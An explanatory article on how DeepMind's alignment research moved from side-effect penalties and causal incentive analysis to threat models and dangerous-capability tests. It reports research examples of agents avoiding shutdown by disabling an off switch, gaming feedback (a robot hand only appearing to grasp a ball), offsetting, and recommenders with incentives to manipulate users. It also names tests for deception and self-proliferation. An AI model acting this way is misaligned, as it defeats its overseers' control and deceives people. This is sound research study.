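# How DeepMind's alignment researchers moved from side effects and incentives to threat models and dangerous-capability evaluations

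## DeepMind's safety teams and the change to be explained

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in 2010, hoping to build an AI that could do almost anything useful, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Its best-known early systems learned to play games such as Go by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The merged company builds Gemini, a family of large language models. These are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions or write code.

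DeepMind has long employed researchers to work on the dangers of AI more capable than any that exists yet. Around 2018 to 2020, several of them were studying how to stop an agent from disturbing its surroundings more than its task required, and how to predict what an agent would gain by manipulating people. By 2024, DeepMind safety researchers were testing Gemini models for skill at hacking and deception, and had helped write Google's rules for acting on the results. Three things could account for the change: the researchers' own judgment, the arrival of large language models, and the merger with Google Brain, which brought product demands.

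### The teams

Rohin Shah, who now heads DeepMind's AGI safety work, told Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that the company had a safety team well before he joined. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Victoria Krakovna, a member of that earlier team, announced its public blog in September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, posted under her forum name, Vika (2018). In the blog's first post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted safety problems into three groups, which are roughly specification (asking for the right thing), robustness (coping with surprises) and assurance (monitoring the system once it runs).

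By May 2022 DeepMind had two technical safety teams, whose leaders described the division of work in a job advertisement, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022). They wrote that Shah's Alignment team generated approaches and Geoffrey Irving's Scalable Alignment team made them scale. Alignment ran many small projects at once and used conceptual arguments to check whether a technique could plausibly work on stronger systems. This was quick but gave "less useful feedback from reality". Scalable Alignment had fewer and larger projects, most of them on large language models, and its main plan was to have models criticize their own answers so that human judges could supervise them. Members of the Alignment team chose their topics fairly freely, but every new project needed a "theory of change", an account of how it would reduce existential risk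 (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster).

Allan Dafoe led a third group, Strategy and Governance, which worked alongside the other two. People differ on whether it counts as a safety team. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Shah speaks of leading one of two safety-focused teams.

The company rearranged all this after the merger. By 2024 its main group for existential risk was the AGI Safety and Alignment team. One part of the team did alignment research, and another, Frontier Safety, tested models and developed the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for severe risks. The team had 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted, and had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. It belonged to a larger organization, led by Anca Dragan, that also handled the safety of the Gemini models already in use. In *Implications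 of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) described a job that covered both existential risk and the safety of current models. Irving has since left, and in 2026 Reed introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organization.

### The people

Krakovna's publications show the change most plainly. In the computer science bibliography DBLP (*Victoria Krakovna*), her safety papers begin in 2017 and for about four years deal with the faults of reward-driven agents. Some are about agents that tamper with their own feedback. Others are about side effects, for which she and her colleagues developed stepwise relative reachability (roughly, a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach). The last title containing "side effects" is from October 2020. Her later papers cover goal misgeneralization (when a system learns the wrong goal despite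 correct training feedback) in 2022, power-seeking in 2023, dangerous capabilities in 2024, and stealth and situational awareness in 2025. Her profile at MATS, a mentoring program for safety researchers (*Victoria Krakovna*), lists side effects among her past research and deceptive alignment (when a model pretends to share its designers' aims) as a current focus.

A list of papers is a rough guide to what someone was working on. It leaves out internal work and most blog posts, and papers often come out months after their authors have moved on to other work. Krakovna was still discussing side effects at length on a podcast in May 2021, seven months after that last paper.

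Tom Everitt mostly kept working on incentives. In late 2020, he and Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute founded a working group on causal models of incentives, according to the institute. ML Anthology's *Richens, Jonathan* lists papers on the theory of agents that Everitt wrote with Richens in 2024 and 2025.

Zachary Kenton, a physicist by training, moved back and forth between the older and newer lines of research. He was first author of *Alignment of Language Agents*, an early paper about language models that he, Everitt and colleagues posted in March 2021. He then led *Discovering Agents*, a paper in Everitt's causal tradition that DBLP dates to 2022, and later joined the team's reviews of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

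Mary Phuong's name appears from 2022, on the goal misgeneralization paper and on those same reviews. She then led the main paper on testing Gemini, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024), which covered persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), self-reasoning and self-modification, and biological and nuclear risk. According to MATS's *Mary Phuong*, she now works on preventing models inside the company from doing severe harm even if they are misaligned.

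### Six terms

The Alignment team used a narrow working definition of alignment. Shah and Irving described it as avoiding situations in which an AI system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. A builder who paints over damp, knowing that the client wants it treated, is misaligned in this sense, while one who misreads the plans is only mistaken.

Misuse is harm that the user intends. If someone asks a chatbot for letters that will cheat pensioners out of their savings, and it writes them, the chatbot has done what its user wanted. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats misuse and misalignment as separate areas of risk, alongside mistakes and structural risks. The newsletter Import AI (2025) distinguishes the first two by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment.

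A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require and nobody wants, such as the gouge movers leave in a hallway while delivering a piano. The research was also concerned with much more serious effects. According to the introduction on AXRP (2021), the podcast on which Krakovna appeared, an AI might threaten humanity by taking drastic steps toward its objective, such as seizing the power supply. An agent that avoided large unnecessary effects would not take such steps.

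For these researchers, an agent has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the agent's reward, whether or not the agent has anything like a wish. A taxi driver who charges by the mile has an incentive to control the length of the route and to find out whether the passenger knows the city. In *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt (2019) used causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and goals, to work out which things a system would benefit from observing and which it would benefit from controlling. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues explained that the work was motivated by a worry that ordinary training might give agents an incentive to avoid correction or manipulate their users.

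A threat model is an account of how a harm comes about. To choose the right lock, a householder needs an account more specific than "burglary", such as "someone climbs in through the kitchen window while we are on holiday". For advanced AI, a threat model describes how developers build the system and how the system then causes a catastrophe.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. Researchers can run the test under safe conditions, and the result is useful whether or not the model has shown any inclination to do the harmful thing. Shah gave Wiblin and Harris the example of checking whether a model can talk someone into making large donations, and said that the work was "not about alignment per se". A model that lacks the capability may still be badly misaligned, but too weak for it to matter much yet. Google DeepMind presented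 a general framework for these tests in 2023 with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

### What came out, and when

The table lists the main publications alongside company events. Blog post dates come from the collection in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), and most paper dates come from DBLP. A paper's date is the month it first appeared in public or at a conference.

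| Date | Subject | Output or event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Side effects | Krakovna and three colleagues post *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* |
| September 2018 | Company | DeepMind's safety researchers open a public blog |
| January 2019 | Incentives | Everitt presents work on causal influence diagrams in Cambridge |
| June 2019 | Incentives | Everitt, Krakovna and others post *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* |
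| October 2020 | Side effects | Krakovna and four colleagues post *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* |
| November 2020 | Tampering | The group posts two papers on agents that interfere with their own feedback |
| Late 2020 | Incentives | Everitt and Carey found the causal incentives working group |
| February 2021 | Incentives | Everitt, Carey and others present *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* |
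| March 2021 | Language models | Kenton and colleagues post *Alignment of Language Agents* |
| May 2022 | Company | Shah and Irving advertise jobs on the two alignment teams |
| August 2022 | Threat models | Krakovna posts the team's opinions on arguments that AGI will end in ruin |
| August 2022 | Incentives | Kenton, Everitt and others post *Discovering Agents* |
| October 2022 | Threat models | Shah, Krakovna, Phuong and others post *Goal Misgeneralization* |
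| November 2022 | Threat models | Kenton and seven colleagues post *Clarifying AI X-risk* and *Threat Model Literature Review* |
| November 2022 | Outside event | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Plans | Krakovna and Shah outline the alignment team's strategy |
| April 2023 | Threat models | Krakovna and János Kramár post a paper on power-seeking in trained agents |
| April 2023 | Company | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain |
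| May 2023 | Capability tests | Google DeepMind and outside coauthors publish *Model evaluation for extreme risks* |
| December 2023 | Company | Google releases the first Gemini models |
| March 2024 | Capability tests | Phuong and colleagues publish their tests of Gemini models |
| May 2024 | Incentives | Richens and Everitt present *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* |
| May 2024 | Company | Google publishes the Frontier Safety Framework |

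### Three explanations

The researchers may have come to judge other work more useful. Perhaps the methods for limiting side effects ran into technical problems, or perhaps the people developing them decided that catastrophe was more likely to have a different cause. In that case, the change should have begun when the arguments changed, at different times for different people, and without an outside event to trigger it. Researchers should also have compared dangers in writing and explained why some deserved more of their time. Some of the new work could have been of no use to a product team. Anyone who still believed in an older line of research would have continued it.

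Another possible explanation is that the technology changed. Researchers studying side effects tested their ideas in small simulated grid worlds, where a program can work out which states an agent has put out of reach. Nobody can do that for a chatbot's effects on its users, but testers can check whether a model writes working code. If language models drove the change, the timing should match the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, DeepMind's own Chinchilla in 2022, and ChatGPT at the end of that year. The new papers should be about such models or use them, and older questions should reappear in forms that suit them. Safety researchers elsewhere, whose employers did not merge, should have moved in the same direction at about the same time.

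The remaining possible explanation is pressure from the company. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In the announcement (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis told employees that the work ahead called for greater speed and spoke of products that would improve billions of lives. If this pressure changed the safety teams' research, the change should come after April 2023, or at the earliest in the preceding months, when by Hassabis's account the leaders of the two groups were already coordinating. The new work should be tied to Gemini and its release dates. Work unrelated to products should shrink, even if the researchers doing it still thought it valuable, and ideally there would be some record of managers moving people or assigning them new tasks.

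More than one of these explanations can be true, and one can work through another. For example, a researcher who gave up on side effects after seeing what GPT-3 could do changed her mind because of the technology. The test for separating the first two explanations is whether her reasons would have held if language models had never arrived. Similarly, the company may have imposed the testing of Gemini, or it may have supplied the models and staff for tests that researchers already wanted to run. The end of the side-effects papers, the threat-model reviews of 2022 and the Gemini tests could also have had different causes.

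The word "pivot" may overstate what happened. Everitt's line of work never stopped, and the teams were growing fast by 2023, so new subjects could take a larger share of the effort without anyone abandoning an old one. The authors also changed along with the subjects. Of the five people who wrote the 2020 paper on side effects, only Krakovna is among the 27 people who wrote the 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities. The teams' priorities had not settled by 2024 either. In the December 2025 interview, Shah told Wiblin that over the past year or two his team had come to need people who would get obvious safety measures working inside Gemini more than people who would find the ideal method and write a paper about it.

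## The earlier research: side effects and incentives, 2018 to 2021

A designer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning has to write a reward function, the rule that scores what the agent does. Rewarding the task itself is usually manageable, but the designer also has to account for everything else the agent might affect. A robot that earns points for carrying a box has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path unless the reward function subtracts points for broken vases, and nobody can list every object worth sparing. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to state all the things that an action does not change.

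DeepMind's side-effects researchers looked for a single penalty that would cover any side effects the designer had forgotten to list. Everitt and his coauthors, who worked on incentives, also started from the problem of badly chosen rewards, but they wanted to find the flaws in a system's design, ideally before anyone built it.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the problem into two choices. The designer picks a baseline, which is the state of the world to compare with the actual one, and a deviation measure, which is a number for how far the two have come apart. At every step the agent then receives

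task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

where d is the deviation and β is a weight. A large β makes the agent cautious, and a small one lets it put the task first.

Their deviation measure rests on reachability, or how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If the best route from state x to state y takes N steps, then

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where γ is a discount equal to 1 or slightly below it. (Where chance plays a part, R is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy.) With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. With γ at 1, the undiscounted case, distance stops mattering. In a world without chance, R is then 1 for every state the agent can get to and 0 for the rest.

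Relative reachability compares the actual state s with the baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The result is the average, over all |S| states x, of how much less reachable x is than it would be from the baseline. Because of the "max", states that have become easier to reach do not offset the losses.

A simpler measure would penalize an agent only for how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The researchers rejected it because it ignores the size of the damage. Once an agent has broken one vase, it can never get back, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking a hundred more adds nothing. With relative reachability, the penalty grows as more states become unreachable. In the researchers' example, two vases give four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. By the same count, breaking both puts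 three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4.

In a slightly larger example, a robot lives in a house with five rooms and one vase, which is either whole or broken, so there are ten states. The robot has to go from the hall to the study. The short route goes through the dining room and takes two steps, but the robot will knock over the vase, which stands in the doorway between the hall and the dining room. The long route reaches the dining room through the kitchen and the pantry, and takes four steps. Each step reduces the robot's reward by 1.

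While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all ten states, since it can go anywhere and could break the vase at any time. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach the five states with a whole vase, so the undiscounted penalty is 5/10, or 0.5. If this penalty applies once, the short route incurs a penalty of 0.5β, while the long route takes two extra steps. The two routes are equally good when 0.5β = 2, so β = 4. The robot walks around the vase when β is above 4 and goes straight through when it is below 4.

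The baseline determines whether the robot is penalized only once. Suppose the house is always compared with its starting state, in which the vase is whole. The robot is then penalized 0.5β on entering the dining room and another 0.5β on entering the study. The total is now β, so the robot takes the detour at any weight above 2. A longer walk after the accident would lower the threshold further.

### Choosing a baseline

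The starting state is the obvious baseline, and it works as long as nothing moves except the agent. Krakovna and colleagues showed how it can fail otherwise with a gridworld modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish travels along the belt toward a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and the dish is not in its way. But once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi in it, and a penalty based on the starting state counts that against the agent. The agent therefore took the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best performance and 0 is the unsafe behavior, it scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

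The inaction baseline compares the world with what it would be by now if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline fails in another gridworld, where a vase rides along a belt and will smash at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so rescuing it puts the broken-vase states a few steps further away. That counts as a small loss of discounted reachability on every remaining step. The highest-scoring plan is to take the vase off, collect the 50 points and put it back on the belt. The agent learned to do this, which the researchers call offsetting. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the penalty again did harm. The undiscounted version avoided the problem because an agent that has saved a vase can still break it later,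 so it loses no reachability.

The third option, stepwise inaction, came from Alex Turner's group at Oregon State University, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it when they revised their paper in 2019. It compares the present state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent receives a penalty once for each change, when it makes the change, and undoing the change later doesn't cancel the penalty. This comparison alone misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact after that step, and by the time it smashes, the baseline includes the smashing too. The researchers therefore simulated both states forward with the agent idle and compared the two futures.

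Relative reachability with stepwise inaction passed the sushi test, the vase test and a third test in which the agent had to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. The researchers said the combination was not a complete solution, because there might be bad incentives they had not thought of.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured something else. Where Krakovna's group asked which states an agent could still get to, they asked how well it could still do at other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra reward functions. For each of these, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could go on to earn if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

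Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

which is the total change in those prospects compared with doing nothing. The designer divides this by a scale, normally the sum of the Qᵢ(s, nothing), multiplies by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward.

Surprisingly, the extra goals can be random. The researchers used 30 random reward functions by default, and found that five were enough. They suggest this works because an action that helps or hinders one goal tends to do the same to others. Wrecking a machine in a factory, for example, spoils nearly every plan anyone might have for the factory, including the one the designer should have specified. Relative reachability is a special case of AUP, with one extra goal for each state.

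AUP also penalizes gains, which discourages the agent from disabling an off switch. In one gridworld, the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Disabling it leaves the agent better placed for almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Turner and colleagues tested five gridworlds, and AUP with the stepwise inaction baseline passed all of them. They ran relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, and that agent disabled the off switch and put the rescued vase back on the belt. AUP also failed the vase test when they gave it the inaction baseline, and the switch test when it penalized only losses. The researchers concluded that their better results came from these design choices, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices.

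DeepMind's blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* likewise treated the choice between penalizing losses and penalizing all change as separate from the choice of measure. In their revised paper, Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalizing all change can hinder improvements people would welcome.

The penalty's weight, λ, is easy to get wrong. In most of Turner's gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. The agent's prospects for every other goal then drop to zero, which makes the penalty λ and the net reward for finishing 1 − λ. The net reward is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67, but it is negative for any weight above 1, so the agent never finishes the task.

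### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, called the earlier penalties "somewhat ad-hoc" and tried to derive one from the simple assumption that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They chose a hypothetical second task at random from all possible goal states and gave the agent extra reward for being in a good position to carry it out. An agent that has smashed a vase gets no extra reward for future tasks that involve putting flowers in it.

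By itself this brings back the sushi problem, because some future tasks involve the sushi. The researchers' remedy was an imaginary second agent. It follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, for as long as the real agent has been working, and then both set off for the future goal. The reward arrives only when both have got there. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one n′, then in a world without chance the future task is worth

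γ^max(n, n′)

If the real agent has broken the vase, n is infinite and the task gives no reward. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, n′ is infinite and the task gives no reward no matter what the real agent does, so the agent has no reason to take the dish.

The researchers proved that this removes the incentive to interfere. An agent that follows the default policy has n = n′ and receives γ^n′ for each future task. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, no other behavior can earn more from the added reward. The researchers also showed that this reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability in a world without chance. Chance makes the problem harder. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should stand aside on those occasions and still protect the vase on the other nine. That requires comparing its behavior with what would have happened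 on that particular occasion, which the researchers did not see how to do outside a simulator.

Their experiments compared the method with adding no reward and with a common alternative, rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state. In the last two gridworlds, variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent collects coins and can jam boxes against walls on the way. The numbers are average counts of bad behavior per episode.

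| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method performed perfectly on every board it could run on, but it ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. On that board, the neural network left about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the added reward.

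The 2020 paper also withdrew the group's advice of a year earlier on baselines. Suppose a robot leaves the house to go shopping, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues now recommended the inaction baseline, which runs the default policy from the start of the episode. Under that baseline, the agent had returned the rescued vase to the belt. To prevent this, they proposed changing the task reward so that the agent earns points for as long as the vase is intact, not just for lifting it. A few months before, writing as Vika (2020), Krakovna had written in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that a baseline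 that catches delayed effects also tends to reward offsetting.

### Incentives on a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) offered tests for what a given design would encourage, rather than ways to change what an agent does. The tests use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows stand for cause and effect and the agent's goal is called the utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it decides.

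Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The main chain of arrows runs

original opinions → model of the user → posts → later opinions → clicks

Posts also directly affect clicks, since people click on what interests them. People's original opinions partly determine their later ones. "Posts" is the decision and "clicks" is the utility.

A response incentive exists on a variable if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. To test for it, one first deletes the arrow into the decision from any observation that doesn't help predict the utility once the decision and the other observations are known. Then one looks for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision. The model of the user helps predict clicks, so its arrow stays, leaving a path from the user's original opinions through the model to posts.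 The recommender can therefore have an incentive to respond to those opinions, as its designers intended.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. Formally, under every optimal policy, changing the decision's effect on that variable alone would change the expected utility. A diagram permits such an incentive if it contains a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. Posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect clicks, so the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. The researchers describe a plausible way this could happen. An emotional user may be easier to predict, so the agent could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

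The recommender would also benefit from setting the user's *original* opinions if it could, but it has no incentive to control them because no arrow runs from posts to original opinions. The group arrived at this distinction gradually. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) argued that an incentive should predict behavior, and so should cover only things the agent can influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gave a definition that took this into account.

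The diagram also suggests a fix. If the recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, the user's later opinions do not affect its reward, so it no longer has an incentive to manipulate them. The model has to represent the user as they were at the start, or the effect of earlier posts would again influence the reward through the model's predictions.

Everitt and colleagues proved each test sound and complete. If the path is missing, no system that fits the diagram has the incentive. If the path is present, at least one such system does, though not necessarily the one being designed, so a diagram can rule out an incentive in a particular design but can't confirm one. The researchers also noted that a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, requires someone to know the causal structure already, and is poorly suited to structures that change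 over time. Their results covered a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one.

The researchers point out that the control test also does not detect side effects. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks might still radicalize its users by accident. Knowing that an agent has nothing to gain from some harm is useful, but it does not replace a penalty for causing the harm anyway.

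### Objections and replies

Three researchers in Switzerland, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, wrote the fullest technical critique of impact measures, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). They called the approach promising but found unsolved problems in every part of the formula. Lindner later worked at DeepMind and was a coauthor, with Krakovna, of the 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities.

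One problem with using inaction as the baseline for a side-effects penalty is that doing nothing is often dangerous. An agent that stops steering on a highway will crash, and a penalty measured against that crash offers little protection. Krakovna and colleagues had made the same point about a car on a winding road, where an agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing. A better default, such as following the road, is hard to define without referring to the task.

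Lindner and colleagues also considered offsetting unsolved. They objected to Krakovna's proposal to keep rewarding the agent after the task is done for three reasons. The reward might be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the finished state, many tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They thought causal diagrams like Everitt's might help separate the consequences of a task, which the agent should leave alone, from incidental effects, which it should clean up. They sketched how this might work for tasks with a clear goal, but did not resolve how it would work for other tasks.

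Their objection about values seems to me the hardest to answer with a better formula.

If an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, it may choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty's weight only makes the AI shut the plant down. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) can in principle use extra goals that reflect what people care about, but then the designer has to specify those values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

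The weight, λ, is also hard to choose. Turner and colleagues suggested starting high and lowering λ until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues replied that the range of good weights can be very narrow, so a designer lowering λ in steps might go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. Work on this problem continues outside DeepMind's old program. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to AUP with a method that adjusts λ automatically while the system runs and gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

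Relative reachability is also hard to compute because it needs a value for every pair of states. Twenty objects that can each be in two conditions make about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that the exact measure was unworkable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a sample of representative states. In December 2019, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a test suite in *SafeLife 1.0* and judged that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

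Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli replied six months later in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Its levels have billions of possible states. The agent has to build or remove certain cells, and the side effect to avoid is disturbing green cells, which are not part of its reward. They trained a neural network to compress what the agent sees into a single number, and used that number as AUP's only extra goal.

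AUP's results varied by task. On the easiest building task, it caused 28% as many side effects as a standard agent. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward, and on a removal task it reduced side effects by only a quarter. It did best where new cells kept appearing at random, with 39% of the side effects and 111% of the reward. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any change from the starting state, protected green cells better on two of the static tasks but usually earned no reward in the changing one. The agents were tested on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew.

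This was real progress on scale, though SafeLife is a grid with one kind of damage that a program can count. *AI Agents Should Be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to simple environments such as gridworlds, because they need to observe the state of the world. This slightly overstates the requirement, since Turner's agent saw only a window of 25 by 25 squares. But none of these papers offered a way to measure impact in an open-ended setting such as an office or the internet.

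Some critics doubted that solving all this would matter much. One contributor to the forum discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* argued that splitting a problem helps only when the parts can be solved separately. The contributor thought a solution to alignment would probably include something like an impact measure, but that working on the measure by itself would not make the rest of the problem any smaller. Others expected a trade-off, because a penalty that ruled out every catastrophe without referring to human values might also rule out most useful work. Some also worried that methods for stopping a cleaning robot from breaking vases would fail on a system much more intelligent than its designers.

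The forum post *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argued that critics often faulted impact measures for failing at something they were never meant to do, and that they could be useful in several ways. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a full solution, but it leaves open whether impact measures were a better use of researchers' time than the alternatives. Gridworld results could not settle that question either.

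### What the papers can show about why the work stopped

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reported their best results so far and proposed a good deal of further work, but DeepMind's group published no sequel. The proposals included a more reliable neural network, more complex environments, environments with randomness, and learning from people which future tasks matter.

The unsolved problems listed in these papers are not evidence that technical failure ended the work. Authors routinely list open problems, whether or not they mean to work on them. The relative reachability paper ended with a similar list, but the group carried on, and the paper's call for more theory led to the definitions and proofs of 2020. Everitt and colleagues also published a list of limitations, and their research continued for years. Evidence of technical failure would be a paper reporting that a central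 idea had failed or no longer seemed worth pursuing, and none of these papers reports either.

The last side-effects paper came out two and a half years before the merger with Google Brain, so the merger cannot explain why the series ended, even allowing for long delays between research and publication. The dates do not show which of the other two explanations is right, because GPT-3 appeared in the same year as the future-tasks paper. A researcher could have lost confidence in impact measures because of language models, the objections above, or both. Krakovna's list of papers has a gap of nearly two years after November 2020. She probably changed her mind during that gap, so there are no papers from the time to show why.

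## The conceptual reviews: what the 2022 threat-model work did and concluded

Talks and blog posts partly fill the gap in Krakovna's list of papers after November 2020. One of the earliest came from Rohin Shah, who had just finished his doctorate and joined DeepMind. According to the announcement *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), he was to speak on the importance of threat models on February 14, 2021, four months after the last side-effects paper. Shah thought alignment researchers had great trouble deciding what to work on. He proposed that they first choose a threat model, then judge research by how much it reduces the chance of the catastrophe that model describes.

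Undated slides with the same title probably come from that talk or one close to it. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divided a threat model into a development model (how people build AGI) and a risk model (how it causes a catastrophe). Researchers need the risk model to know what needs a remedy, and the development model to tell whether a remedy will apply to real systems. Shah added that both halves must describe the same AGI, and that the field had no compelling examples yet.

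Shah illustrated this with two incomplete threat models. In the first, AGI maximizes a utility function, a fixed score for outcomes, and so plans to gain power, survive and collect resources. That is a risk model, but it doesn't explain how anyone would build such a system, and Shah drew a shrug in place of an estimate of its likelihood. The second began with reinforcement learning or language models. Shah found both plausible routes to AGI but had no account of the harm, so he put the shrug under "solutions". He listed impact penalties only on the slide for the first model, as a possible remedy for utility maximizers.

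Shah's own candidate was bad generalization. In his account, neural networks trained on many tasks develop general skills. When the world changes, as in a pandemic, the AI adapts competently but stops doing what people want. His remedies included better training objectives, searching for failures during training, and examining the network to see which concepts it had learned. He listed neither impact penalties nor tests for dangerous capabilities.

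By Shah's standard, impact penalties were hard to defend because they were meant for a threat whose likelihood nobody could estimate, though he did not call them useless. The standard also makes the researchers' judgment hard to separate from changes in the technology, because a development model is a claim about how companies will build AI. Anyone who adopts Shah's method has to reconsider their research when the leading way of building AI changes. GPT-3 was less than a year old when he gave the talk, and his examples already included language models.

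### Ten threat models in a grid

In May 2022, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* listed threat models among current projects. That November, Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues (2022) published *Threat Model Literature Review* and a shorter companion post setting out their categories and their own view. The eight reviewers summarized ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe and listed the strengths and weaknesses of each. They judged each account by how much it would help them think of alignment projects and choose among them, and warned that this was not a verdict on the works as a whole.

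Paul Christiano wrote two of the ten accounts, both of them stories. Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Nate Soares, Evan Hubinger and Andrew Critch each wrote one, as did Michael Cohen and his coauthors. The tenth was by Shah, who had not published it in writing before.

The reviewers sorted these accounts by what goes wrong technically and how that leads to catastrophe. One technical cause is specification gaming, in which the training feedback is wrong. They counted feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. In a well-known example, people watching through a camera rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

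The other cause is goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is correct. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as well as before. Its goal had apparently always been to reach the end of the level.

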